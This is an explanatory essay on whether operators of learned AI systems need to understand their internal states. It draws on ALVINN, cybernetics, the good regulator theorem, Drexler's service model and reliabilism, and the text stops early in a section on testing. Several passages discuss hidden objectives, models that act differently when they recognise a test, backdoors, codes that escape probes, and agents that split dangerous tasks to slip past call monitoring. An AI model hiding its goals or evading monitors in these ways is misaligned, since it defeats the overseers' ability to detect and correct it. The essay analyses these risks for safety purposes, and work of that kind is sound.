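# Must the designers of a learned AI system understand its internal states to operate it safely?

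## What it means to understand a learned system

A learned system, such as a chatbot or an image classifier, is a computer system whose behaviour comes from numbers fixed by training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers choose how the system trains, but training determines its internal workings, and the engineers often don't know what those are. The question of whether they need to know in order to run the system safely is nearly as old as the idea of a learning machine. A vehicle that steered itself down a Pennsylvania highway in the early 1990s illustrates most of what makes the question hard.

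Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, steered the vehicle with a system he called ALVINN. It was a neural network, in which simple arithmetic units pass numbers to one another along adjustable connections. According to *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992), the software shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through four intermediate units, and took the steering direction from a row of thirty output units that ran from sharp left to sharp right. A person trained it by driving for a few minutes while the software adjusted the connections until the outputs matched the person's steering.

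One network trained this way on two miles of divided highway and then drove about four miles by itself. When it came to a bridge with barriers along the edge, it swerved so badly that the safety driver had to take over.

The system had learned to steer by grass, which was present all along the training stretch but absent on the bridge. In training, a strip of green median filled the upper left corner of the image. The patch looked bigger the further left the vehicle drifted, so its size was a good guide to how far right to turn.

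According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 retelling, Pomerleau discovered this only after long tests of the network's responses to different images, but his thesis gives no order of discovery. It presents two kinds of evidence, a test and a diagram of the network's connections. In the test, the network steered almost exactly as the person had on an ordinary highway image, but steered far off on a similar image with a guardrail in the upper left corner. Its average steering error over the 32 test images with a guardrail was more than double its error over the whole set of 180. The diagram shows that the connections from the upper corners of the image were strong and that the network largely ignored the centre and the bottom, where the road is. The test shows that a guardrail upsets the steering, and the diagram gives a reason, from which one can guess that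 bridges, passing cars and anything else that appears in the corners will upset it too.

The repair also used information about the network's internals. Pomerleau first tried a standard remedy, adding random speckle to the training images, but the steering got worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. Pasting in or recolouring whole shapes worked better. He did this three of every four times a training image was shown, mostly near the upper corners, and grew the pasted shapes along the contours of the network's connection strengths so that they would look like things the network responded to. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles on the same highway, a record at the time. The safety driver had to step in again when the road changed width, because the network could not handle the change and knowing about the grass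 did not help with this new problem.

### A network with two parameters

The vocabulary is easier to pin down on a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a car steers from just two measurements. The number x₁ comes from the painted lane line and x₂ from the patch of grass. Each expresses how far the car has drifted: +1 means all the way left, 0 means centred, −1 means all the way right. The network computes

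- z = a·x₁ + b·x₂
- h₁ = z if z is positive, otherwise 0
- h₂ = −z if z is negative, otherwise 0
- steering = h₁ − h₂, where a positive number is a turn to the right

If a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, and the car drifts left so that both measurements are 0.6, then z is 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.6, h₁ is 0.6, h₂ is 0, and the car correctly turns right by 0.6.

The *parameters*, also called weights, are a and b. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every image. Waibel, in *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides, counts 3,994 of them in Pomerleau's network; large language models have billions. The values h₁ and h₂ are *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes one input, and they change with every image. The *internal state* is the activations at a given moment plus any memory carried over from earlier steps. ALVINN had no such memory. A *representation* is the way the activations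 encode a piece of information. In this network, h₁ encodes how far left the car has drifted and h₂ how far right. The *mechanism* is the algorithm that uses these representations to produce the output. Here, it estimates the drift by counting the grass a bit more than twice as much as the line, then turns by that amount.

Nobody chose the 0.3 and the 0.7. Suppose training begins from arbitrary values, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. On the image above the network steers by 0.36 where the person steered by 0.6. The training rule nudges each parameter upwards in proportion to the error multiplied by that parameter's own input. But on the training road the line and the grass always agree, so the two inputs are equal, and the two nudges are equal as well. The gap between a and b therefore never changes. It began at 0.4 and it ends at 0.4. The error disappears once a and b add up to 1, and the only pair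 of numbers that fits both conditions is 0.3 and 0.7. Other starting values lead elsewhere. On the bridge, where the car is centred (x₁ = 0) but the grass has vanished (x₂ = −1), the results come apart:

| Starting a, b | Trained a, b | Training road, drift of 0.6 (correct: 0.6) | Bridge, car centred (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, −0.2 | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
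| 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| −0.2, 0.8 | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

All four networks drive the training road perfectly, and no test on that road can distinguish them, but the last one turns hard left off the bridge. Their designer chose the units, the examples and the nudging rule, which are the same for all four.

Real training is messier than this, and what a network learns depends on the data at least as much as on the starting values, but the same thing happens. Pomerleau wanted training images of a vehicle that had strayed from its lane. To avoid swerving in traffic to get them, he shifted ordinary images sideways in software and filled the gap at the edge by stretching nearby pixels, which smeared the painted line. He recounts in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that the length of the smear happened to correlate with the correct steering direction, so the network learned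 to steer by the smear, which does not appear on real roads. A more realistic way of filling the gap cut the steering error by 37% on a hundred test images. Even without such accidents, what the network learned was specific to the road it was trained on. Pomerleau (1989) reports in *ALVINN* that the internal representation differed dramatically from one set of training conditions to another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, writing that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

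### Access, reading and explanation

"Understanding" a network can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

Access is the least demanding of these. Someone with *black-box access* can only give the system inputs and see its outputs. Someone with *white-box access* can also read its parameters and activations, and usually alter them. A *behavioural test* judges a system only by its outputs, so it requires only black-box access. Having access to a system doesn't mean knowing anything in particular about it. Pomerleau had every number in ALVINN on his own computers from the first day, but the vehicle still steered toward the barrier.

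The next level of understanding is the ability to read some property from the internal state. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a network's activations. In the two-parameter network, a probe for "the car is too far right" would only need to check whether h₂ is above zero. On the training road it would always be correct, in all four rows of the table. On the bridge, with the car dead centre, it would wrongly indicate a drift to the right in three of the four. The probe shows that the information is present under the conditions of the training road, but not what the network computes it from or whether the probe will stay accurate under other conditions. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about the many probing studies of the late 2010s, that care is needed in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information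 in a network. In large networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes even reading a property difficult. One response is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope will be easier for people to read.

An explanation of the mechanism is more than either. It covers which representations the network uses and how it computes the output from them. Someone who knows that the network weighs grass against line at seven to three can predict what will happen on a bridge before the car gets there. Research that seeks such explanations is called *mechanistic interpretability*, and it tests them by intervention. One method is *ablation*, which removes or zeroes an internal component to see what it contributed. If b is set to 0, the phantom drift on the bridge goes away, and on the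 ordinary road the car turns only 0.3 times as far as it should, so most of the turn came from the grass. Another method is *steering*, which here means changing the activations during a run to change the behaviour.

Pomerleau's thesis shows how far apart these levels can be, even in a network with only four hidden units. He could often tell what a unit did from a picture of its connections, such as detecting a road on the left. But one such unit also had strong connections from the far edge of the image that this didn't explain, and he concluded that pictures of this kind support only a rough explanation. In another network, two of the four units seemed harmful because they pushed against the correct steering direction for almost every road position. A chart of one unit's activations didn't reveal its function, since it was active for a wide range of roads. He worked that out only when he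 multiplied the activations by the outgoing connections and looked at the wrong steering directions as well as the right one. The two units suppressed wrong steering directions, and in doing so they slightly suppressed the right one too.

A result in the same chapter supports the opposite view. Pomerleau deliberately trained a network on a road without left turns. He found it hard to see from the picture of its connections that anything was wrong, but a chart of the output for every position and angle of the road made the defect obvious. The chart plots only the output, so a patient person with black-box access could have drawn it. It worked because Pomerleau knew which two quantities to vary, and he notes that such quantities are harder to find for speech or handwriting.

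### What "safe" can mean

The word "safely" is equally vague. An engineer who calls a system safe may mean only that it seldom fails in its *operational domain*, the conditions for which someone has approved it. Pomerleau measured something close to this. He ran a tube from a bucket of water to the vehicle's rear axle, let it drip along the vehicle's path, and measured how far the trail lay from the centre of the road. On a 140-metre stretch, the average distance was 6.9 centimetres for the network and 5.7 for the human driver. This is a good safety measurement of its kind, and it requires no knowledge of the network's hidden units.

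"Safe" can also mean that the system will not fail disastrously, even on rare occasions. Good average performance does not guarantee this. Such failures usually occur under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system encountered in training or testing and those it encounters in use. Pomerleau doubted that longer training would have fixed the bridge problem. Grass is a reliable guide on almost every mile of highway, so a network can minimise its average error by continuing to rely on grass, even if this causes a large error, and possibly a crash, on the occasional bridge.

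In the most demanding sense, understanding a system means knowing that it has no hidden objective, that is, that it does not behave well under examination while pursuing something else. ALVINN does not illustrate this problem, since nothing about it suggests an objective beyond matching its driver's steering. The concern applies to systems capable of *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that a test is going on. A simpler, related problem is the *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, often because someone planted it. Anyone who tested ALVINN on enough bridges would have discovered the grass habit, but testers may miss a backdoor or a hidden objective because they may never try the cases that would reveal it.

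The question divides into nine, one for each pairing of the three kinds of knowledge with the three kinds of safety. The entries below are provisional. They follow from the driving case where it applies, and from the definitions alone in the last column.

| | Low failure rate in known conditions | No rare catastrophe | No hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to internal states** | Not needed: outputs can be measured | May be enough for an alarm when the state looks unfamiliar | Little use without knowing where to look |
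| **Reading a property** | Not needed, though it may help to trace errors | Helps if the reading stays right in the rare case; the probe on the bridge does not | Could expose the objective, if the probe reads that and not something that merely accompanies it |
| **Explaining the mechanism** | Not needed, though it may speed up a repair | Can predict a failure that no test has yet met | Would settle the matter if the explanation were complete |

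Pomerleau developed methods that could provide the alarm in the middle column. They use the numbers a network computes to estimate how far to trust its steering in the current scene, and one tries to reconstruct the camera image from the network's internal state. An operator could use such an alarm without knowing why the network fails.

A rare catastrophe can become an ordinary failure rate once testers anticipate its cause. If they think of bridges and add them to the test route, they can measure how often the system fails there, and they no longer need to understand its internal states. Whether testing is enough therefore depends largely on how much of the world the testers can think of in advance, which varies enormously between a vehicle on one highway and a system that answers any question from anybody. Someone who calls understanding unnecessary when tests can measure the failures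 may not disagree with someone who calls it essential for avoiding rare catastrophes.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The dispute predates most learned systems. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He remarked that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing regarded the teacher's ignorance as a normal feature of teaching, not a cause for alarm. He had already distinguished knowing a machine's internal states from predicting its behaviour, though participants in the later debate repeatedly conflate the two.

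In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built. But he worried that, because machines act faster than people, people may not understand what a machine has done until long after it has finished, when criticism comes too late to prevent a disaster. To avoid this, he wrote, our understanding "should in general develop pari passu with the performance of the machine", that is, at an equal pace. His main example was an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of work and training. Wiener thought that with such programs, the designer and operator lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

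He also saw why an off switch doesn't solve the problem. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no signals back about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator who has a switch but no information may not know that he should use it until it is too late.

Wiener asked only for understanding that comes in time to intervene. Working out the mechanism in the laboratory six months later would not meet this demand, but a crude, prompt warning might. Where people cannot intervene in time, Wiener said, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. They then need to know the goal rather than the mechanism, which may be no easier for a learned system.

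Arthur Samuel, whom the checkers program could beat, replied to Wiener in September 1960 in *Science*, which had also published Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, barring the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

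Wiener had opened his article by rejecting the claim that nothing can come out of a machine which has not gone into it, so the two men were partly restating their premises. Samuel had a fair case for the checkers program. By Wiener's own description, it only adjusted the weights of a fixed list of factors that people had given it. ALVINN is harder to reconcile with Samuel's claim. Its grass habit did go in, in the sense that it came from the training rule and two miles of median strip. But Pomerleau didn't knowingly put it there, so its origin was no help to him at the bridge. Samuel's claim, even if true, is therefore not reassuring when nobody knows what went into the machine.

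In comments on Wiener drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's preoccupation with the dangers of automation almost paranoid and his fears "largely unjustified". He conceded that computers had outgrown the limits that had reassured Wiener in 1952. Samuel's dismissal of these fears was reasonable enough for the computers of 1981, most of which ran rules that somebody had written down.

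People today hold three positions that descend from this exchange. The first is that understanding a system's internal states is necessary, because without it nobody can rule out failures that tests miss, especially a hidden objective. The second is that it is unnecessary, because engineers can make a system safe by testing it, limiting what it may do and checking its results, as Eric Drexler argued in 2019. The machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi put it more bluntly to Scientific American, saying that people trust their own brains all day with no idea how they work. The third is that understanding is useful but not necessary, because it helps engineers find faults sooner and repair them better, but other evidence can be enough to show that a system is safe. Pomerleau roughly took this third position in his thesis. He disputed that a black-box solution to a difficult problem is entirely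 useless, but wrote in the same passage that it is critical to know a system's limitations where mistakes can be catastrophic, as they can on a highway.

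## The theoretical case that knowledge of the inside is not needed

A respectable body of theory supports the view that engineers can manage without knowing a system's internal states. Much of it comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which Wiener and others developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Cyberneticians often dealt with systems they could not take apart, such as brains, factories and economies, so they asked how much a person could control them from outside.

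### Ashby's sealed box

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, took the idea of the black box from electrical engineering. An engineer has a sealed device with input and output terminals and wants to learn what he can about it. In one of Ashby's examples, a secret bombsight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it.

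His method was to write everything down. The experimenter decides which levers count as inputs and which dials count as outputs, and logs their positions from one moment to the next. Then he looks for repetition. If a given reading under a given lever position always leads to the same next reading, he can replace the log with a table and predict the box from it. In one of Ashby's examples the lever has two positions, α and β, and the dial has four readings, f, g, h and j. Seventeen observations in a row give this table of what comes next:

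| Lever | after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | never seen | h | f |

This table contains nearly everything that someone who only has to operate the box needs to know. One cell is empty because the reading g came up only once, at the start, when the lever was at α. Nothing in the table leads back to g, so the experimenter can never return to it and try β. Ashby thought such gaps were very common in practice. One of his examples was an enemy mine that explodes while someone is investigating it.

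Ashby also made clear that anyone studying a black box can learn only some re-coding of the log, which doesn't determine the wiring because indefinitely many circuits produce the same behaviour. A heavy wheel on a spring, turning in a trough of liquid, can match an electrical circuit so closely that no test of inputs and outputs will tell them apart. Ashby saw this as useful because an engineer can study whichever of the two is more convenient. But the two machines are equivalent only because their outputs match for every input. The four two-parameter steering networks produced matching outputs for every input the training road could offer, but their outputs differed at the bridge.

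A black box with memory is harder to predict from outside, because its response depends partly on a state the observer can't see. Ashby's answer was that the observer can use the box's history in place of the hidden state. In his example, a friend's dog cringes when a car goes past, which baffles a visitor until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. The visitor can then predict the cringing without examining the dog's brain. This works if the observer knows enough of the history and if different histories leave different traces. A chatbot's operator can log whole conversations. The training data is also part of the chatbot's history, but it is too much text for anyone to derive a prediction from.

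Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied these ideas to running companies. *Glossary of rules for the viable system*, an extract from his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, contains two "regulatory aphorisms". They state that nobody has to enter a black box to understand the nature of the function it performs, or to calculate the variety it might generate. Variety is Ashby's term for the number of distinguishable states. A manager can know what the accounts department is for, and how many different reports it could send him, without knowing how the clerks do their sums. Beer did not expect outside knowledge to give complete control. In *The science of the unknowable*, Pickering (2004) reads all of Beer's work as an attempt to build systems that adapt to surroundings they can't fully control, in a world that can always surprise us.

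The aphorisms fit ALVINN well. All its outputs were for steering, so whatever happened in its hidden units, the worst it could do was turn the wheel the wrong way. The same calculation is just as easy for a language model but much less helpful. A model that chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible answers that are a thousand pieces long. This bound rules out nothing that anyone is worried about. Knowing that the box's function is to continue text doesn't help much either, because the text may be a poem or a command that another program will carry out.

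### What the designer of a thermostat has to know

Beer's regulators act on a system as well as describing it, and the simplest regulator that does this is a thermostat. Suppose a room must stay between 19 and 25 °C, the range that Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Every ten minutes the thermostat reads the temperature T and follows one rule: heater on if T is below 21, off otherwise. The room then changes according to

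new T = T + h − k·(T − outside temperature)

where h is the warming from the heater in ten minutes (zero when it is off) and k is the fraction of the difference between inside and outside that leaks away. The rule mentions neither h nor k. Here is what it achieves in three rooms, one of them in two kinds of weather, if the temperature starts at 21:

| Room | h | k | Outside | Temperature inside |
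|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flat | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0 °C | stays between 19.95 and 21.45 |
| Draughty hall with a big heater | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0 °C | stays between 19.32 and 21.82 |
| Flat with a weak heater | 0.8 | 0.05 | 10 °C | stays between 20.45 and 21.25 |
| The same flat | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 °C | sinks towards 16 |

The thermostat works in very different rooms because it responds only to the error, whether the cause is a draught, an open window or a failing radiator. The person who installs it therefore doesn't need to understand the plumbing, but he does need to know that the heater warms the room instead of cooling it, that the reading isn't hours out of date, and that the heater is strong enough. If the heater runs without stopping, the temperature levels off at h/k degrees above the outside temperature. In the last flat, h/k is 16. He could learn that number by leaving the heater on overnight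 and comparing the indoor and outdoor temperatures in the morning. This is still knowledge of behaviour, which Beer thought anyone could get from outside. It is also the knowledge that matters most, because a heater too weak for winter would work without fault all autumn.

A more serious drawback of feedback is that it needs an error before it can act. Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and Ashby illustrated this with a cow in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But icy air on the skin also triggers extra heat production, before the brain cools at all. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can never remove the variation completely. That doesn't matter when a living room cools by one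 degree. But where the first error may be a disaster, feedback comes too late, and the operator needs a way to respond to disturbances before they cause errors, as the cow does when its skin senses cold air.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

That paper's proof, which takes about a page, does not show that people must find out how a learned system works in order to control it. According to its title, every good regulator of a system must be a model of the system, which seems to imply that they must and so to refute everything above.

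Conant and Ashby consider a system in which events s occur and a regulator that responds with actions r. Each pair of an event and an action leads to a definite outcome z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes scatter. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower H(Z). They assume that the events have stable probabilities, or at least that these change only slowly, and that a table of probabilities p(r|s), the chance of each action given each event, describes the regulator completely. To keep the proof short, they also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same spread of outcomes. Their conclusion is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a fixed mapping from events, r = h(s). The mapping h is the "model" in the title. (It has nothing to do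 with the heater's h.)

A small example shows why this is true. Let the weather s be −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, let the regulator add −1, 0 or +1, and let the outcome be the sum. If the regulator always adds −s, the outcome is always 0 and the entropy is zero. Now suppose that when s = 0, the regulator adds 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is then 0 five times in six and +1 once in six, and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits. The regulator would do better to always choose the action that gives the more common outcome. The general proof uses the same reasoning. If two actions in response to the same event lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the action with the likelier outcome always lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes them. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary. The simplest optimal regulator therefore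 uses only one action for each event.

The theorem therefore requires at most a model of behaviour. In the example, the whole model is r = −s, which contains no information about what causes the weather. Conant and Ashby place their kind of model close to the black-box case, which ignores internal states and compares only inputs and outputs. The regulator must contain this mapping, but nobody has to know that it is there. The thermostat, for example, maps each temperature to "on" or "off". Conant and Ashby allow that a model may simply have developed as the regulator was improved, which is a fair description of training a neural network.

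Conant and Ashby's measure of success is also odd for anyone interested in safety. Their theorem treats lower entropy in the outcomes as better, so a heating system that held a room at exactly 40 °C all year would have zero entropy and count as perfect. They begin with a set of good outcomes, which would exclude such a system, but the theorem doesn't use that set.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that the regulator in the proof has perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A device that merely copies the state to its output would count as a model. Virgo and colleagues add that even under its own assumptions, the proof doesn't cover every good regulator, as Conant and Ashby admit in their paper. The theorem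 excludes some equally successful regulators that are not models, treating them as unnecessarily complex.

Both critics offer a replacement. Wentworth's regulator receives information in two parts and can keep only a summary of the first. It is like a clerk who reads a file in the morning and must answer a question in the afternoon using only notes. One word of notes is enough if the question is always whether the client has paid, but if the question could be anything about the client, the notes must preserve everything in the file that bears on the client. Wentworth proves that when decisions must be optimal, the regulator must store as little as possible, and the later questions are varied enough to tell any two states of knowledge apart, the shortest adequate summary is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the state of the system. A general-purpose assistant meets these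 conditions at least roughly, so it is plausible that such systems contain real models of their surroundings. This gives researchers a reason to look for those models, but it doesn't follow that operators must find them.

Virgo and colleagues change the definition of success to something closer to safety. They call a regulator good if there is some set of combined states of the regulator and its environment that lies entirely within the acceptable range and that the two never leave once inside. They prove that an observer can always describe such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as signals come in. But the observer supplies the description, and the beliefs may be trivial, as with machines that do their job without any apparent model. On this account, too, a regulator can succeed without anyone knowing its mechanism. Being sure that it will succeed is harder,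 because someone has to show that no state in the set leads out of it. That requires filling every relevant cell of Ashby's table, including the one under g and β, and keeping track of the regulator's internal state, or of enough history to replace it.

### Drexler's controls at the boundary

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gives the most developed version of this argument as applied to modern AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for a task, rather than a single agent with plans of its own. In a short chapter on opacity, he writes that deep learning produces representations that people often can't make sense of, and that it would be unwise to assume this will change. He claims that engineers can nevertheless understand and control such systems at a higher level, by attending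 to what goes into the components and what passes between them.

He first argues that information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its algorithms, internal state and outputs. Inference can extend a system's knowledge, but only so far. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. The same limit applies between components, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however cryptic its messages are.

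Information theory supports his claim. If a component computes its output Y only from an input X, then Y can't carry more information about a secret than X does. Suppose the secret is one of sixteen equally likely door codes (four bits), and the component receives only one bit, which indicates whether the code is even. Whatever the component does with that bit, the next component can guess the code correctly at most one time in eight, instead of one in sixteen. An engineer can rely on this limit without inspecting the component's parameters.

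This premise still holds for general-purpose language models, but it covers much less than it did. It still protects a password that a model has never received, but it protects general knowledge far less well, because developers train these models on a large part of everything people have written and nobody has a list of what is missing. A developer who removes one subject from the training data must also consider whether a capable model could reconstruct it from neighbouring subjects, much as a recruiter who deletes an applicant's age may leave in the year she finished school. The argument also holds only if X is the sole input, and an agent that can search the web could find the missing information there at any time. The guarantee then depends on engineers correctly restricting what information can reach the agent, and they can inspect those restrictions without understanding the model.

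Drexler argues that developers can also control a component by limiting its memory, computing time and size. Because digital memory is a distinct part of the machine, they can separate doing a task from learning over the long term. This separation suits language models fairly well, since a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, and an operator can start each job from the same state. Agents that keep notes between jobs blur the separation, though an operator can at least delete the notes, and read them if they are in plain language.

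Drexler then argues that optimisation removes abilities that a task doesn't require, just as a race car built for speed can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers train a system hard for one bounded task and penalise its use of computing power, it will have no capacity left for anything else. He expects that a vision system would reliably lack the ability to prove theorems, and a translation system the ability to guide vehicles. He also suggests giving a system an efficient external tool for part of its work. If training penalises computation strongly enough, the system won't develop the same ability internally, so each use of that ability will be visible as a use of the tool.

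Language models have weakened this premise more than any other. A single network now translates, writes programs and attempts proofs, because it was trained to predict text of every kind and almost any ability helps with that. Drexler has since acknowledged that language models combine broad abilities in a single system in a way he hadn't expected, though he points out that developers still adapt them to narrower roles. A network trained from scratch for one role might still behave as he predicted. But a general model told to stick to one role keeps its other abilities, so the operator is relying on the instructions to keep it in that role.

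The premise has a second weakness, which affects even single-task systems such as ALVINN. Stronger optimisation would not have removed ALVINN's habit of steering by the grass, because that habit worked well on the training road. Drexler is careful to rule out only hidden activities that both use substantial resources and are irrelevant to the objective. A backdoor that responds to a single word in the input may use almost no resources, so pressure to save them won't necessarily remove it.

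Drexler's last measure is to monitor the traffic between components. Different tasks use different services, so the pattern of calls indicates what a task is about, even to someone who doesn't know how the services work. A system that organises food production can be expected to call services for cooking and delivery. If it starts to call one for synthesising neurotoxins that could go into food, that should trigger an alarm. Drexler calls this "a kind of 'mind reading'", although it doesn't involve looking inside any component.

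Tool-using agents suit this idea in one respect, because software can log and block every tool call. But the food example relies on services with narrow, informative labels. Many agents have a tool that will run any program they write, and if the log records only that a program ran, someone has to read the program to find out what it did. A general model can also do much of the work internally, without making calls that could be logged. And an agent could divide a dangerous job into pieces that each look harmless. The measure therefore works best where the designers have deliberately kept the tools narrow, which makes the agent less convenient than a general one.

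One of Drexler's proposals does involve looking inside the system. Engineers can test whether an opaque representation contains a certain kind of information by training a probe to extract it. A representation that supports an image-recognition task must contain image information, and one that fails to support it probably contains none. Drexler limits this method to representations that are opaque "but not adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing has shaped them to prevent them from being read.

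A probe can miss information that a network's activations contain. Suppose a network stores a secret bit, 0 or 1, as two activations. The first is a random bit, and the second equals the first if the secret is 0 and differs from it if the secret is 1. Each activation alone reveals nothing about the secret, but the two together reveal it exactly. A probe that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold can be right at most three times in four, and spreading the secret over many activations in the same way brings such a probe close to chance. A more powerful probe would find this secret, but the network could use a more complex code that defeats that probe too. Nothing in particular about ordinary training favours such codes. Training that penalised a network whenever a probe found something might well produce them, since any encoding that the probe missed would escape the penalty.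 A probe that finds nothing is therefore good evidence only if the engineer has some reason to believe that the representation isn't hiding anything, which is exactly what is in dispute when a hidden objective is suspected.

Drexler claims less for this approach than people who cite him sometimes do. He calls transparency desirable. He also lists control measures that work without insight into representations, such as compressing a model to limit how much it can hold and restarting it from a saved state, but says that listing a measure doesn't imply that it is necessary or sufficient. He leaves the choice of measures to the AI community as it gains experience. Elsewhere in the report, he grants that his approach reduces the problem of controlling general agents without solving it. He does establish that designers can know what a component can do without understanding its mechanism, provided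 that the system is built from bounded components, but the most widely used systems today are not built that way.

### Trust from a record of results

If a system is too general for its operator to predict much about its behaviour from its boundaries, the operator can still point out that it has worked so far. In 2021 the philosopher Juan Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma turned this argument into a theory of trust in medical AI. They used computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek had earlier developed for computer simulations. It is based on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A person with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if she knows nothing about the retina. Similarly, computational reliabilism holds that a doctor is justified in believing an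 algorithm's output if the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma think it is a mistake to make trust depend on following all the steps of a large computation, since nobody could do that.

The doctor still needs a reason to think the algorithm is reliable, and the theory includes four kinds. Developers can verify that the program does what they designed it to do, and validate its results against the world. They can test whether the results hold up when the inputs and assumptions change. They can look at the successes and failures of similar methods. Experts in the subject can judge whether the methods and results make sense. Reliability under this theory therefore depends on sound procedures as well as a good score. Judging it takes some knowledge of how the system was developed, but not an explanation of its mechanism. Medicine already uses drugs that work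 for reasons nobody has fully worked out.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A reliable result gives the doctor good reason to believe it but doesn't settle what she should do. Even if a system correctly predicts that a treatment would prolong a patient's life, the patient may not want it.

Under this theory, a record of outcomes can replace knowledge of the inside only if it meets several conditions. Someone has to check the outcomes by a method that doesn't depend on the system, and count failures as carefully as successes. The record has to include enough cases for the failure rate in question, and rare failures require a great many. The cases also have to resemble future ones, and an average doesn't show whether they do. Suppose a steering network handles ordinary road perfectly but fails at every bridge. If one scene in a thousand is a bridge, its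 record is 99.9% correct. On a route where one scene in twenty is a bridge, the same network is right only 95% of the time.

The flat with the weak heater is a similar case. Nobody changed the system, but the weather turned, and months of good results stopped being evidence about the coming night. A record can also become outdated when a developer updates the model but keeps the old name, because the results came from the previous version. As users come to trust a system, they may give it harder cases and check its answers less, which produces more failures and fewer reports of them. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so a good average over ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how the system will handle an attack.

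The generality problem, a long-standing philosophical objection to reliabilism, applies to all these cases. Every result is an instance of many processes, some broad and some narrow, and these can differ in reliability. A single glance may be an instance both of seeing, which is reliable, and of seeing at dusk without one's glasses, which is not. For a learned system, the process might be the model, the model with certain instructions and tools, or the model as used by certain people. Reliabilism alone doesn't determine which description the operator should use. In medical imaging, a hospital can often make a sensible choice because it knows which scanners and patients the record covers. The choice is much harder if the system can recognise an examination and behave differently during it. "This model answering questions" and "this model answering questions under examination" are then different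 processes, and the developer may have a long record of only the second.

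## The theoretical case that outside testing is not enough

Good test results cover only the cases tested. What they imply about untested cases is partly a mathematical question, and the answer for one particular untested case is very different from the answer for the average over many.

### Counting what fits the tests

Suppose a system reads 20 yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant and answers yes or no. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applicants, and a table with one answer for each describes the system's behaviour completely. Each entry can be yes or no, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible tables. A tester who tries 1,000 different applicants learns 1,000 entries and leaves 1,047,576 unknown, so 2 to the power 1,047,576 tables still fit the results. For any applicant he hasn't tried, half of those tables give a yes and half give a no. If he had no reason to favour one table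 over another, he would learn nothing from the tests about how the system would answer for an untested applicant.

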